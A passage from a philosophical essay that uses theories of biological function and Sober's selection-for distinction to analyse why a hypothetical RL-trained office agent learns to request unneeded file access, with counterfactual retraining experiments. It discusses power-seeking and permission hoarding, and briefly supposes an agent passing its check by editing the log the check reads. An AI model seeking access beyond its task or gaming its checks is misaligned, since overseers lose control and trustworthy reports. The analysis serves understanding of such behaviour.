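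With more than two openings, the two rules can differ in which openings gain. Suppose the agent asks for access in 60 percent of jobs, looks for a spare copy of the files in 5 percent and starts at once in 35 percent. Suppose also that each opening has its own weight, that asking and looking always pass the check, and that starting at once always fails. Under the replicator equation, both successful openings gain. Under plain gradient ascent, looking for a spare copy initially loses ground, although it works as well as asking, because asking is so much more common that its weight grows faster. So finding that an agent asks for access and never looks for a spare copy doesn't show that asking worked better.

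Large networks don't follow either formula exactly. Their openings depend on the same weights, so reinforcing requests in invoice jobs may make them more common in database jobs where they never helped. Developers also use update rules that rescale each weight's step. But for the selected-effects theory, why requests spread matters more than how fast, and in both formulas they spread because they earned more reward than an alternative.

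### What Frank proves

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, takes the comparison well beyond two actions. He starts with a population of different parameter values, which can be the traits of animals or the weights of networks, and rewrites the two terms of the Price equation until they read

Δθ = **Mf** + **b** + ξ.

The force **f** is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric **M** is a matrix that stretches or shrinks the step in different directions. The bias **b** covers anything else that systematically shifts the parameters, including momentum, which keeps many training algorithms moving in the direction of their previous steps. The last term, ξ, is noise.

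In a population under natural selection, **M** is the covariance matrix of the traits and **f** holds the regression slopes of fitness on them. As Frank lets the population shrink toward its mean, the regression slopes become ordinary gradients, and in the limit one set of weights is left. With no variation from which to calculate **M**, the algorithm has to supply it. Plain gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction, the natural gradient uses the inverse of the Fisher information, and Newton's method derives it from the curvature at the current point.

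Frank's law shows mathematically that updates to a single network and changes in a population have a common form, so the lack of a population doesn't by itself make the mathematics of training different. Frank says that the law is not an empirical hypothesis and that it begins as a way of dividing a change into parts. The shared form also doesn't establish that weights have functions, because Newton's method fits the law too, and people don't attribute functions to the coordinates of a peak.

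Frank's metric also shows where the two processes differ. If every animal in a population has legs of the same length, selection can't lengthen them, even if longer legs would help. A gradient can change a weight without any variation in that weight. But policy-gradient learning still needs variation in what the agent does, because it can only score actions that the agent has tried. If the agent never asks for access during training, the algorithm has no successful requests to reinforce.

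### One network instead of many organisms

Training adjusts one network, not a population of organisms that inherit different traits. Even when a developer runs hundreds of attempts in parallel, they all come from the same weights, and chance accounts for most of the differences between attempts at the same task.

Training a single system is a problem for theories that require copies or a population, but not for Shea's account, which explicitly covers a single system that learns from feedback. Neander's theory had already excluded the request.

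Garson requires a population whose members use common resources. The best candidates for members are the agent's ways of opening a job, which compete for jobs during training. Each job has only one opening, so the more jobs begin with a request, the fewer chances any other opening has to earn a reward. Some algorithms make the competition explicit. GRPO, which Soubki and colleagues used, has the model answer the same prompt several times and scores each answer relative to the group, so a successful answer lowers the relative scores of the others. Competition is needed because it isn't enough for the openings' probabilities to add up to 1. The proportions of hard and soft rocks on a beach do too, and Garson doesn't think those rocks have functions.

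The difficulty is that the openings may not come from separate mechanisms. If one mechanism in the network produces requests and another starts work at once, then the first has outlasted the second, much as the synapses from the open eye outlasted the others. If a single mechanism can produce either opening and training has only shifted its balance, it is harder to say that one thing survived at the expense of another. Someone could look inside the network to find out. But Garson accepts that a baby's piercing cry can acquire a function by trial and error, and he doesn't first ask whether each kind of cry has its own circuit, so it would be inconsistent to require separate mechanisms in the agent.

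Whether the network's requests meet Millikan's condition depends on what counts as a copy. Each training step changes the network slightly, and the new version's requests resemble previous ones because those earlier requests brought access and raised the reward. This seems to satisfy the wording of her definition if a copy only has to resemble its original as a causal result of it. The requests don't meet the condition if copying requires something that reproduces separately, like a gene.

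Some training methods do use real populations. Frank describes *evolution strategies*, which create many slightly different versions of the weights, test each one and move the average toward those that did best. Suppose the company trained one office agent this way and another by policy gradient, and both learned to ask for access because access helped them finish jobs. If a theory requires a population of networks, only the first agent's request would have a function. It is hard to see why the company should care about this difference, since the explanation of why the agent asks is the same in both cases. This is a good reason not to require many networks, though selection still requires alternatives of some kind.

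### Changes that have a direction

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think the crucial disanalogy is a different one. Mutation is random, whereas a training algorithm changes the weights in the direction that lowers the *loss*, a measure of the model's errors. They think this makes no difference for teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a mental state represents depends on its function. Natural selection and training both optimize something, they argue, which gives us a standard for telling normal cases from abnormal ones.

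The reply is brief but mostly right. In biology, calling mutations "random" means that they don't arise because they would be useful. The historical theories are about why a trait was kept, so whether the variants arose by chance shouldn't matter. A plant breeder who deliberately caused mutations and kept the best results would still be selecting.

The historical theories require a trait to have had its effect before that effect can explain why the trait is there. Directed change can fail this requirement, because a gradient can point to an improvement that hasn't happened yet. In pretraining, the algorithm raises the probability of the word that came next in the text, even if the model would never have written it. Butlin points out that this kind of training gives the system the correct output, while reinforcement learning only scores what the system did. The office agent had to ask for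 access, and get it, before training could reinforce asking.

Directed change therefore poses more of a problem for functions acquired in pretraining than for the agent's request, especially on Millikan's and Garson's theories. Defenders of pretraining can reply that the algorithm keeps measuring the loss after each small change and would reverse changes that made it worse. Past success would then explain why a weight keeps its value, even if not how it first got that value. Godfrey-Smith's emphasis on what maintains a trait supports that reply.

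### Reward stays outside the model

The office agent need not be asking for access in order to get its reward. The training algorithm uses the reward, but in the simplest policy-gradient methods the model never receives it. AI safety researchers sometimes compare this to a breeder who keeps only the dogs that sit on command. After enough generations all the dogs sit, even though none was ever given a treat for it.

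Comparing training to dog breeding is useful but inaccurate in one respect. A breeder doesn't need to know anything about dogs' brains, whereas the training algorithm calculates how each weight affected what the agent did. Training is closer to repeatedly operating on one dog's brain to make it more likely to sit.

Some algorithms do store information about reward in the system. One example is *Q-learning*, which Butlin uses to explain how a system can learn an action that pays off only later. The system keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step the algorithm adjusts the estimate in proportion to

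*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward just earned, γ discounts later rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state. If a later step pays well, its higher estimate raises the estimate for the step before it, and so on back to the first. An agent trained this way could learn to ask for access although the check comes only at the end of the job. It would then contain a prediction of reward, which the simplest policy-gradient agent needn't have.

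None of this counts against the historical theories of function. Zebras don't receive "fitness" either, and their stripes can still be for deterring flies. If anything, it is evidence against the idea that a rewarded behavior must be for the reward. Reward is part of the history of the request, but so are access and finished jobs, and the fact that engineers call one of them "reward" is no reason to single it out as the function.

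### Which stage did the selecting

Developers usually train a model in several stages, which don't all favor the same thing. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) uses Shea's account to distinguish pretraining from later training on human preferences. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that has only been pretrained succeeds when it answers "Warsaw", because pretraining stabilized the production of probable text. If human raters then trained the model to give true answers, "Warsaw" would be a failure. The two models' weights may differ only a little, but their standards of success differ because of how they were trained.

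For the office agent's request, the difference is larger. Butlin notes that a model's outputs during pretraining have no effect on its next inputs. If the model predicts that an office worker in some email will ask for access, nobody gives the model access. Pretraining can make requests common, but it can't have selected them *for* gaining access or any other kind of power, because they gained none.

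In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) objects to placing so much weight on later training, because language models' impressive abilities come mainly from pretraining and it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure determined whether a model represents the world. This is a fair worry about meaning, but it applies less to a particular habit, since a short stage of training can be the reason that one habit survived and another didn't. Reinforcement learning is also becoming less marginal. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a standard stage to which developers devote rapidly growing amounts of computing.

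Developers can also train one model to imitate another's transcripts. Butlin discusses a system that copies a reinforcement learner's behavior, and observes that the usefulness of the original's actions explains the copy's actions only through the training data. If a second office agent learned to ask for access by imitating the first, it might never have gained anything by asking during its own training. On Garson's theory, there would then be no competition over access in the second agent's history. On Millikan's theory, its requests could well have the function of gaining access, because they are copies of requests that got it. The two theories more or less agree about the first agent, so anyone judging a real system needs to know which kind of training it had.

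Developers and customers then choose among finished models. This stage resembles natural selection more than the others do, because there are many models, they differ, and a successful one spreads as exact copies of its weights. If the company trains five versions of the agent and keeps the one that finishes the most jobs, the winner's habits are there partly because of that choice. But selection at this level doesn't guarantee steady improvement. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies the Price equation to AI systems that design their successors, and finds that average fitness is certain to rise only if mutation rates are very low.

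Customers may also want something different from the behavior that was rewarded in training. If administrators get tired of being asked and their companies switch to quieter agents, the market will favor agents that ask less, even though reinforcement learning taught each of them to ask more. Anyone who claims that "selection" gave the request its function should therefore specify the stage, which for the office agent is reinforcement learning on office jobs.

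## Choosing between training history and designers' intentions

Reinforcement learning may explain why the office agent asks for access, but people made the agent, and people usually decide what the things they make are for. A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes, and we wouldn't look to the origin of the metals to decide what the strip is for. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that the strip has the function of measuring temperature because someone put it there to do that, and that it would seem to lose this function if we used the thermostat for something else.

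*Technological Artifacts in Philosophy* describes three ways of extending theories of function to artifacts. A thing's function may be the purpose for which people make or choose it, the capacity for which people keep reproducing it, or, following Cummins, its contribution to a larger system. The choice hardly matters for a can opener, because people design can openers to open cans and keep making them because they do. It matters for the office agent, because nobody designed its habit of asking for access, and the company may not know about it. The company wanted an agent that could do office work, which *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) would call its "techno-function", the technical capabilities that its designers intended.

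### Deployment functions

A 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, works out how intentions could give functions to parts that nobody designed. ("Etiological" functions are those that depend on history.) The paper is about what the states inside an AI model represent, for example whether a pattern of activity in a language model stands for grapefruits or only for words. On one popular approach, which draws on Millikan and Shea, the answer depends on what training selected the pattern for. The paper proposes *deployment functions* instead. An AI system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do it. If a firm deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is the chatbot's function, even if it learned by predicting the next word.

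Assigning functions to the system's parts is harder. According to the paper, Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque networks get no functions from anyone's intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. The paper's counterexample is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans couldn't have known about the plates, but they wanted the concrete to survive the sea, and the paper concludes that forming the plates was the minerals' function. In general, a component has a deployment function if what it does contributes to the deployment function of the whole system, even if the engineers know nothing about the component.

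The Roman concrete example answers Hurshman's argument as the paper presents it, but it doesn't favor intentions over history. If Roman builders kept using the recipe because their harbor walls stood up, the plates help explain why later batches contained those minerals. A selected-effects theorist would also say that the minerals' function was to form plates, and that theory doesn't require the builders to know about the plates either.

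Suppose the office agent requests access at the start of each of 100 jobs, 30 of which involve a locked folder. In those 30, the request helps with the work the company deployed the agent to do, so gaining access is the request's deployment function. In the other 70, access contributes nothing. If we judge whatever mechanism in the network produces the requests, it is malfunctioning in those 70 jobs, whereas if we judge each request separately, those 70 requests have no function.

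The paper's definition is supposed to improve on Cummins's role functions by allowing for malfunction, but it seems to have the same problem, since a component that contributes nothing would have no function to fail at. According to the paper, a malfunctioning component fails to make its "characteristic" contribution. The agent's record in the 30 successful jobs might determine which contributions are characteristic, but a component that had never succeeded would have no such record.

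The definition also leaves open whose intentions count, since it mentions designing, deploying and using without ranking them. An employee who uses the office agent to collect other people's passwords gives it the deployment function of collecting passwords, whatever the company intends.

### Whether researchers need the history

The paper's main argument for deployment functions is that they suit interpretability research, the study of how networks work inside. Researchers in this field want to predict failures, fix bad behavior and build more useful models, concerns the paper calls "largely ahistorical". On this view, they want to know how a component helps with the tasks we use the model for now, which may not be what training stabilized it for. The paper cites *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which describes two ways to find out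 what components do, neither requiring a record of training. One is to take the network apart and work out the role of each piece, and the other is to start from a concept and look for the piece that corresponds to it.

Training history can still affect what researchers should conclude. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses the idea that a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, and allows that these may be the conditions of training. Suppose a pattern of activity in the office agent tracked locked folders throughout training, but also appears for archived folders, which exist only on a customer's system. If only training conditions are relevant, the pattern represents locked folders and misrepresents archived folders as locked. If conditions on the customer's system also count, the pattern may represent folders that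 are locked or archived, in which case there is no error.

History also matters for fixing bad behavior, one of the paper's examples of what researchers want to do. If a company disables the mechanism behind the 70 unnecessary requests without knowing what kept it in the network, the next round of training may well restore it.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, raises a different objection to historical theories. Theories that explain representation by selection became credible by explaining animals without language, which evolved to feed and flee, and Cojocariu argues that they lose their explanatory force for systems whose training selects for linguistic adequacy. This is a serious objection to using pretraining to explain what a model's words mean. It is weaker against the claim about the request, because reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for finishing jobs,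 which required folders to actually open.

### What the optimizer passes on

Millikan's theory can also give the request a function that doesn't depend on competition between habits. When a chameleon moves onto a new background, cells in its skin rearrange their pigment to match. Roloff, who borrows the example from Millikan, assumes for illustration that this hides the animal. The mechanism's function is relational, because it is supposed to produce whatever color matches the chameleon's background. On an odd enough background, it may produce a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. Natural selection can't have favored that particular pattern, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the chameleon, because the mechanism produces patterns in order to hide it. Millikan calls this a *derived proper function*.

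According to Roloff, a product inherits a function from its producer if two conditions hold. The producer must perform that function by first performing another of its functions, as the skin hides the animal by first making a pattern. It must also have made the product in roughly the way that has led to success in the past. Functions that the producer performs side by side don't pass to the product. Blood, for example, carries oxygen and nutrients at the same time, but it doesn't do one by doing the other.

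The training algorithm, or optimizer, is a plausible producer of the agent's request. Engineers copy its code from project to project because it reliably raises reward, which is roughly how Millikan says an item gets a function. The algorithm raises reward by changing the agent's habits, and the request is one of those habits, so it inherits the function of raising reward. If engineers also copy the code because it runs fast on their chips, the request doesn't inherit the function of running fast, because changing habits isn't what makes the code fast.

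This account can also imply that the request's function is to gain access. A bee's dance tells other bees where to find nectar, so if today's nectar is to the southeast, today's dance has the function of sending them southeast. Similarly, we could say that the optimizer's function is to produce habits that bring about whatever earns reward in a given environment. In this office access earns reward, so the request has the function of gaining access as a step toward raising reward. But this relies on a fairly generous description of the optimizer's function. Raising reward is the nearest answer because it follows from the plain description.

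Garson grants that derived functions work but finds them inelegant, since Millikan first denies functions to anything that doesn't reproduce and then restores them through an extra distinction. Roloff replies that derived functions don't add a second theory. Once we accept that some mechanisms have relational functions, saying that a particular green pattern is for hiding a chameleon just describes more specifically what natural selection kept the mechanism for. Roloff also thinks this defense doesn't rule out Garson's functions. The request could therefore have the function of gaining access on Garson's theory and the derived function of raising reward.

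The derived account has the clear advantage that the habit itself needn't have been selected, so someone who doubts that an agent's ways of starting a job form a population can still accept the account. The producer does need a history, however. Roloff notes that a device with no proper function has none to pass on, so a brand-new algorithm on its first run would give its products no function unless we let its inventor's intentions supply one.

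The account is less useful for diagnosis because it does little to distinguish one habit from another. If reinforcement happened to strengthen the agent's "Good morning" along with its requests, the optimizer produced both in much the usual way, and both apparently have the function of raising reward.

Roloff's discussion of drugs raises a similar problem. Garson and the philosopher David Papineau point out that nicotine and alcohol release dopamine directly, without the rewarding outcome that would normally release it, and so reinforce whatever behavior led to taking them. They claim that these habits have no derived functions, because the learning mechanism isn't working normally. Roloff answers that Millikan requires the process to be only approximately normal, since otherwise a false belief couldn't count as a belief. The parallel in training would be an agent that learns to pass the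 automatic check by editing the log that the check reads. On Roloff's reasoning, this habit also inherits the function of raising reward and performs it perfectly.

Once the company deploys the agent and stops training it, there is usually no reward left to raise. This needn't make the request a malfunction. Roloff distinguishes a broken coffee machine from a working one with no coffee in it, and the deployed request is like the working one. But the result is odd, because the request can never again do what it is for, even when it gets the agent into a folder the job requires.

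### Ends that a task brings with it

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, finds a further source of purposes in the task itself. For Aristotle, an oak grows and reproduces because of its own nature, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Fourie classes AI systems with the bed, since their ends come from design, training and deployment. But an end that people impose makes other things necessary for reaching it, as a house requires bricks and beams. Aristotle called this *hypothetical necessity*, and Fourie uses it to explain why AI systems might acquire resources that no designer told them to acquire. Fourie writes that when training rewards long-range planning and resources are scarce, acquiring them can become necessary, and that this "is not a malfunction."

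Hypothetical necessity fits the 30 jobs with a locked folder well, but in the other 70 the access isn't necessary for anything. Even if the agent can't tell in advance which folders are locked, it doesn't strictly need to ask every time, because it could try the folder first. Fourie also allows for accidents, such as Aristotle's case of a man who goes to market and happens to meet someone who owes him money, but training produced the unnecessary requests far too reliably for them to be accidents of that kind.

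In this case, training connected the usefulness of access to the agent's behavior. Without such a connection, usefulness wouldn't explain the behavior, just as crops' need for rain doesn't explain why it rains. Fourie's account is better at explaining why so many different tasks would reward a system for gaining access.

Fourie concludes that we should manage such tendencies as features of AI systems and not expect to eliminate them like bugs. That may be right for systems with long, open-ended tasks, but it seems too pessimistic about this habit, because the company could have the check deduct a little reward for each request the job didn't need. Fourie also suggests shortening the period over which a system plans, but that would help less, because the system benefits from the request within a single job.

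### When fine-tuning changes the function

Developers and customers often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further, usually on a narrower task. If functions depend on training history, fine-tuning can change them. Deployment functions change more easily. If the company reassigns the agent to answering customers' emails, its deployment function changes immediately, even though its weights stay the same.

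Suppose a customer fine-tunes the agent on jobs in which every folder is already open, and the new check doesn't score requests. Starting a job with a request now earns the same reward as starting without one, so on average training doesn't change the habit, and the agent may go on asking in 98 percent of jobs. Godfrey-Smith's emphasis on recent selection implies that getting access will eventually stop being the request's function, because it no longer maintains the habit, but it is hard to say when. Griffiths suggested looking back over a period in which a useless trait would have started to decay. Mutations gradually degrade an animal's useless organs, but a network's useless habit may not decay at all unless training changes the weights behind it for some other reason. For networks, it would be better to ask whether any recent stage of training rewarded the agent for getting access.

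Now suppose the new check deducts 0.1 for each request. In the earlier example with two openings and a single weight θ, the agent starts out asking for access on 98 percent of jobs (θ ≈ 3.9), and the natural gradient lowers θ by 0.1 per unit of training. The rate therefore takes about 39 units to fall to half of jobs. Plain gradient ascent, which changes very common habits slowly, takes about 570. For much of that time the agent will still usually ask, although recent training has only penalized asking. A customer who sees the requests persist might wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning rewards them.

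Fine-tuning can also give the same habit a new function. If the customer's check rewards the agent for keeping the administrator informed, requests may earn reward because they tell the administrator that a job has begun. After enough of this training, the request's function on Godfrey-Smith's view is to notify the administrator, even if its wording hasn't changed. Its derived function would still be to raise reward, because derived functions don't depend on what the reward measures.

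### Purposes that nobody intended

Deployment functions all come from someone's intentions, so they are poorly suited to finding purposes that nobody intended. Like the motivational definitions of power-seeking, they put the 70 unnecessary requests in the same category as the typing error that opened the payroll files.

The opposite problem arises when gaining power does help with the job. If the agent finishes more work by hoarding permissions, then hoarding contributes to what the company deployed it to do. Under the definition in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, hoarding is therefore a deployment function of whatever component does it, even if the company doesn't know about it and would object. The definition handles Roman concrete because it doesn't require anyone to know what the parts are doing, but for the same reason it can't separate the means people wanted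 from the means they didn't.

The intention view handles some cases better, such as new inventions. *Rethinking Biological Functions* observes that a newly invented gadget can have a clear function even though it has not been selected. *Selection is Inescapable* answers that functions in biology and in technology may be different things, and that people also select artifacts, often consciously, for particular purposes. This reply works if the company trained five agents and kept the best one. It is less convincing for the first prototype of a new device, which has a purpose before it has done anything.

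More importantly, the training history gives no reason to think anything is wrong with the 70 requests. Training kept them because they get access, so by that standard they are working properly. To explain why the agent shouldn't make them, the company has to appeal to what it wanted the agent for. An outside auditor with no training records can often judge this too by reading the company's instructions and watching the agent work.

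The kind of unintended purpose that should worry people is an effect that explains why training selected a habit, but that nobody designed, deployed or used the system to produce. Finding one requires separate evidence about the training history and about people's intentions. For the office agent, the intentions are easy to check, because the company can say which of the 100 jobs called for wider access. It is much harder to establish that training kept the habit of requesting wider access because of the access itself.

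## Separating what training selected for from what came with it

The company knows that its agent learned to ask for access and that jobs opening with a request passed the check more often. That doesn't show that training kept the habit because of the access. The requests might have helped jobs pass the check in some other way, or they might have spread because training strengthened a different behavior that tends to occur with them.

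### Sober's sorting toy

The philosopher Elliott Sober explained this difference in 1984 with a child's toy, a closed cylinder with several levels separated by holes that get smaller toward the bottom. Balls of different sizes start at the top, and shaking the cylinder sorts them. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga 2011) describes a version in which the small balls are all red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow, so only red balls reach the bottom. Sober says there has been selection *of* small balls and selection *of* red balls, because the balls at the bottom are both. But there has been selection *for* smallness alone, because the balls got through due to their size.

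To find out whether size or color took the small red balls to the bottom, Sober imagines balls with only one of the two properties. A large red ball would have stayed near the top, while a small ball of another color would still have reached the bottom. The same reasoning works for a polar bear's thick coat, which is warm and heavy. A heavy coat that let the cold in wouldn't have spread among polar bears, but a warm, light one would have. There was selection for warmth, and the weight came with it. On the selected-effects theory, a trait's function can only be an effect it was selected for, so the coat's function is to keep the bear warm.

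The toy is misleading in that it works as a filter, whereas selection needn't remove anything, as Luque (2016) points out in *From Toys to Games*. Imagine ten birds on an island with plenty of food, two of which digest it twice as fast and so have more time to breed. Every bird leaves offspring, but the fast digesters' genes spread faster, so there is selection for fast digestion even though nothing has been filtered out. Reinforcement learning resembles the island more than the toy. The agent can go on opening some jobs without a request for a long time, so we need to explain why requests became more common.

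Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that when two traits always occur together, nothing in natural selection can settle which one it favored, because nature, unlike a dog breeder, has no intentions. Sober's toy seems to answer this, since it has no intentions either and its holes still sort balls by size, regardless of color. Luque thinks the toy succeeds only at first sight, and replaces it with a computer animation in which balls multiply. Blue balls copy themselves faster than red ones of the same size, so there is selection for color but not for size, and no ball is removed. Biologists usually have to imagine what would have happened if the two traits had occurred separately, but AI developers can often separate them, rerun training and see.

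### Training the agent again

*Counterfactual training* means repeating a training run with one causal path to reward removed, to see whether the behavior still develops. The office agent example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose that when reinforcement learning begins, the agent opens a job by asking for access with probability 0.10. It succeeds on 80 percent of jobs when it asks and 50 percent when it doesn't, so asking raises average reward by 0.30. Each step of the natural gradient, the update rule from the earlier example with two openings, adds this difference to the log-odds of asking, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The log-odds start at ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20. After 10 steps they are −2.20 + 3.00 = 0.80, a probability of 0.69. After 20 steps they are 3.80, and the agent asks in 98 percent of jobs.

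The company then goes back to the original weights and repeats the training with an administrator who refuses every request. Jobs that open with a request now succeed 60 percent of the time. The agent gains no access by asking, but part of the check is a language model that reads the transcript and gives higher scores to behavior that looks cautious, so asking still has an advantage of 0.10. After 20 steps the log-odds are −2.20 + 2.00 = −0.20, and the agent asks in 45 percent of jobs. So 0.20 of the original 0.30 advantage came through access and 0.10 through the grader.

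Two more runs would complete the experiment. In one, the administrator grants requests, but the company deletes the requests from the transcript before the grader reads it. In the other, the administrator refuses requests and the company still deletes them.

| Training run | Success after a request | Success without one | Advantage of asking | Probability of asking after 10 steps | After 20 steps |
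|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both paths open | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Requests hidden from the grader | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Requests refused | 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Both paths cut | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The grader supplied only a third of the habit's advantage in the original run, though comparing 0.45 with 0.98 might suggest nearly half. Probabilities flatten out as they approach 1, so the shares add up properly only in log-odds, which rose by 6 in that run, 4 through access and 2 through the grader. It would be a worse mistake to conclude that access had no effect because the habit develops even when the administrator refuses every request. Given 60 steps instead of 20, the agent with the refusing administrator would also ask in 98 percent of jobs, but access would still have supplied two-thirds of the advantage in the original run. The company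 should compare how fast the habit grows, and do so over several repetitions, because chance makes training runs differ.

The shares may also not add up. Suppose the advantage had been 0.25 in the run with requests hidden from the grader. Access alone would then contribute 0.25 and the grader alone 0.10, but the two together would contribute only 0.30, perhaps because the grader's generosity saves some jobs that access would have saved anyway. The overlap of 0.05 belongs to both, and no further experiment would divide it between them.

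A refusal can do more than withhold access, because the agent reads it and might give up on the job or look for another way in. In a cleaner version of the experiment, the administrator replies "done" but changes nothing, like a placebo in a drug trial. Refusing the finished agent's requests wouldn't show how the habit arose, because the agent would already have it.

Artiga's reading of Sober explains why a test of this kind is legitimate. In the toy example, we change a property of the ball, keep the cylinder and the shaking the same, and ask whether the same balls would still have ended up at the bottom. Artiga also allows us to keep the trait fixed and change something in its environment, as long as we still ask whether the same outcome would have come about. The refusal case fits this description because the jobs, the grader, the algorithm and the starting weights are the same in both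 runs, and the company looks for the same habit.

On these numbers, the request has two selected-effect functions, which the theory allows. Its main function is to gain access, and a lesser one is to look cautious to the grader. The company would probably want to know about both, because if it fixed the permissions, the agent would still make requests it no longer needed, and the grader would still reward them.

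The same method can narrow down what "access" means. Suppose the administrator usually answers a request by opening the whole department's files, although the job needs one folder. The company could train the agent with an administrator who opens only that folder. If requests spread just as fast, the other files made no difference to their spread, like the redness of the balls, so the original training involved selection of wide access but selection for getting into the folder only.

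### What is the frog snapping at?

Some rival descriptions are hard to separate this way. The usual example is the leopard frog, which flicks out its tongue at any small, dark thing that moves past it. In the frog's natural surroundings these are often flies, which are food. We could say that the snap is for catching flies, or food, or small dark moving things. The choice determines whether a frog that swallows an air-gun pellet has made a mistake. It has if the snap is for catching flies, but not if it is for catching small dark moving things. This is the *indeterminacy problem*. Most of the literature on it concerns what the state in the frog's brain represents, but the same problem arises for functions.

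The candidate functions of the office agent's requests for access are getting access, finishing jobs, getting reward and gaining power as such. Each implies a different standard of failure. In the 70 jobs out of 100 that involve no locked folder, a request that gets access has succeeded if its function is to get access, but has contributed nothing if its function is to finish jobs. If its function is to gain power as such, a request succeeds even when an administrator refuses access but gives the agent a company credit card.

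In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga separates two sources of the problem. *Horizontal* indeterminacy arises because several events along one causal path can each help explain why selection kept a mechanism. *Vertical* indeterminacy arises because a single event has many properties. The mosquito a dragonfly catches is small, nutritious and free of poison, and all of this mattered to the dragonfly's ancestors. For the office agent, deciding whether training selected for access, finished jobs or reward is a horizontal problem, since one leads to the next. Deciding between access and power is a vertical problem, because getting into the folder is itself a gain in power.

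The horizontal problem exists because selection usually acts through a chain of effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives Neander's example of antelopes with altered hemoglobin. The hemoglobin helped them take up more oxygen, which let them graze on higher ground, where the summer pasture was richer. They became healthier and left more offspring. The hemoglobin was selected for all of these effects. Similarly, the request brought a permission, the permission opened a folder, the open folder let the agent finish the job, and the finished job passed the check.

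Counterfactual training can't single out one link in this chain. The habit loses the advantage it gained through access if the company cuts the link between the request and the permission, between the open folder and the finished job, or between the finished job and the reward. Artiga makes this point against philosophers who hope that Sober's distinction will identify what the frog represents. The distinction separates properties that played a causal role from properties that didn't, and here all the candidates played one.

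Pushing the counterfactuals further seems to give every behavior the same function, as Goode and Griffiths pointed out in 1995. Suppose we argue that the frog's snap is for catching food because, if flies hadn't been food, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that was. By the same reasoning, if food hadn't helped frogs survive and breed, they would have evolved to catch whatever did. The snap is then for getting things that increase fitness, and so, apparently, is everything else that any animal does. Similarly, we could argue that the agent's request for access is really for reward, because the agent would have learned some other opening if access hadn't led to reward. The same argument applies to every habit that reinforcement learning has ever strengthened, so we learn nothing about this one from it.

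### Neander's answer and Millikan's

Neander settles the frog's case by asking what its visual system could respond to. The system can't detect whether something is nutritious, so it can't have been selected for responding to nutrition. It was selected for responding to small, dark, moving things. When a part has a chain of effects, at least if the question is whether the part is working, Neander prefers the most specific effect, which is the one the part produces without having to do something else first. If blocked fallopian tubes prevent a pregnancy, we don't say the ovaries are malfunctioning, although pregnancy is among the things ovaries were selected for.

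On this approach, the function of the request is to get a permission granted. If the folder then turns out to be corrupt, or the check has a bug, the request has still performed that function.

Millikan's theory starts with the mechanism that uses a representation, which she calls the consumer, rather than the mechanism that produces it. What the representation means depends on what the consumer has needed in order to do its own job. The frog's digestive system gets nothing from smallness or darkness, so the frog's brain state means that there is food. The office agent's request doesn't have to represent anything, but we can borrow the idea by treating the rest of the agent's work as the consumer. The later steps need certain files to be open to finish the job. The request's function is therefore to open the files that the job needs, and it doesn't do this in the 70 jobs without a locked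 folder.

Both answers can be pushed too far. If the function is Neander's "most specific" effect, we might wonder why it isn't simply to send a message. Millikan's critics say that the consumer system in the frog needed food that wasn't infected, with no crow nearby, and so on without an obvious end. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, notes that the two camps don't agree about what the right answer for the frog would look like. He takes this as evidence that there isn't one, and compares the case to vague words like "bald", which we can use perfectly well without a sharp boundary.

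In *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, Fagerberg and Garson hold that only a part's most immediate effect is ever its function, and that later effects are benefits of the part doing its job. They argue that the parts of a body are supposed to do different things, but if functions extended to later effects, the heart, liver and lungs would all have the function of keeping us alive. They also argue that if the function of every car component were to make the car go, then whenever one faulty component stopped the car, we would have to say that all of them had failed.

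The argument from different parts is strongest against the far end of the chain, where it rules out reward as the function because everything that reinforcement learning strengthens leads to reward. It is weaker against effects in the middle, such as opening the files that a job needs, because not all the agent's habits have that effect. Fagerberg and Garson would reply that opening the files depends on the file system as well as the request, just as circulating the blood depends on veins as well as a heart. The argument from repairs seems better, and it suits the company's purposes. If requests get permissions but jobs still fail, it makes sense to look for the fault further along the chain.

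For most practical purposes, the request can be described as either "for getting permission" or "for opening the files the job needs", provided that whoever makes the claim says which one they mean, since the two descriptions give different results for the 70 jobs. Neither implies that the request is for power as such, because power is a more general description of something that has already happened, not a later effect in the chain.

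### A breadth test

Sober's method can't separate access from power directly, because we would have to imagine a request that brought access without power, and gaining access is gaining a kind of power. Artiga makes the same point about color. We can ask whether a ball got through because it was red or because it was small, but not whether it got through because it was red or because it was colored, since nothing can be red without being colored.

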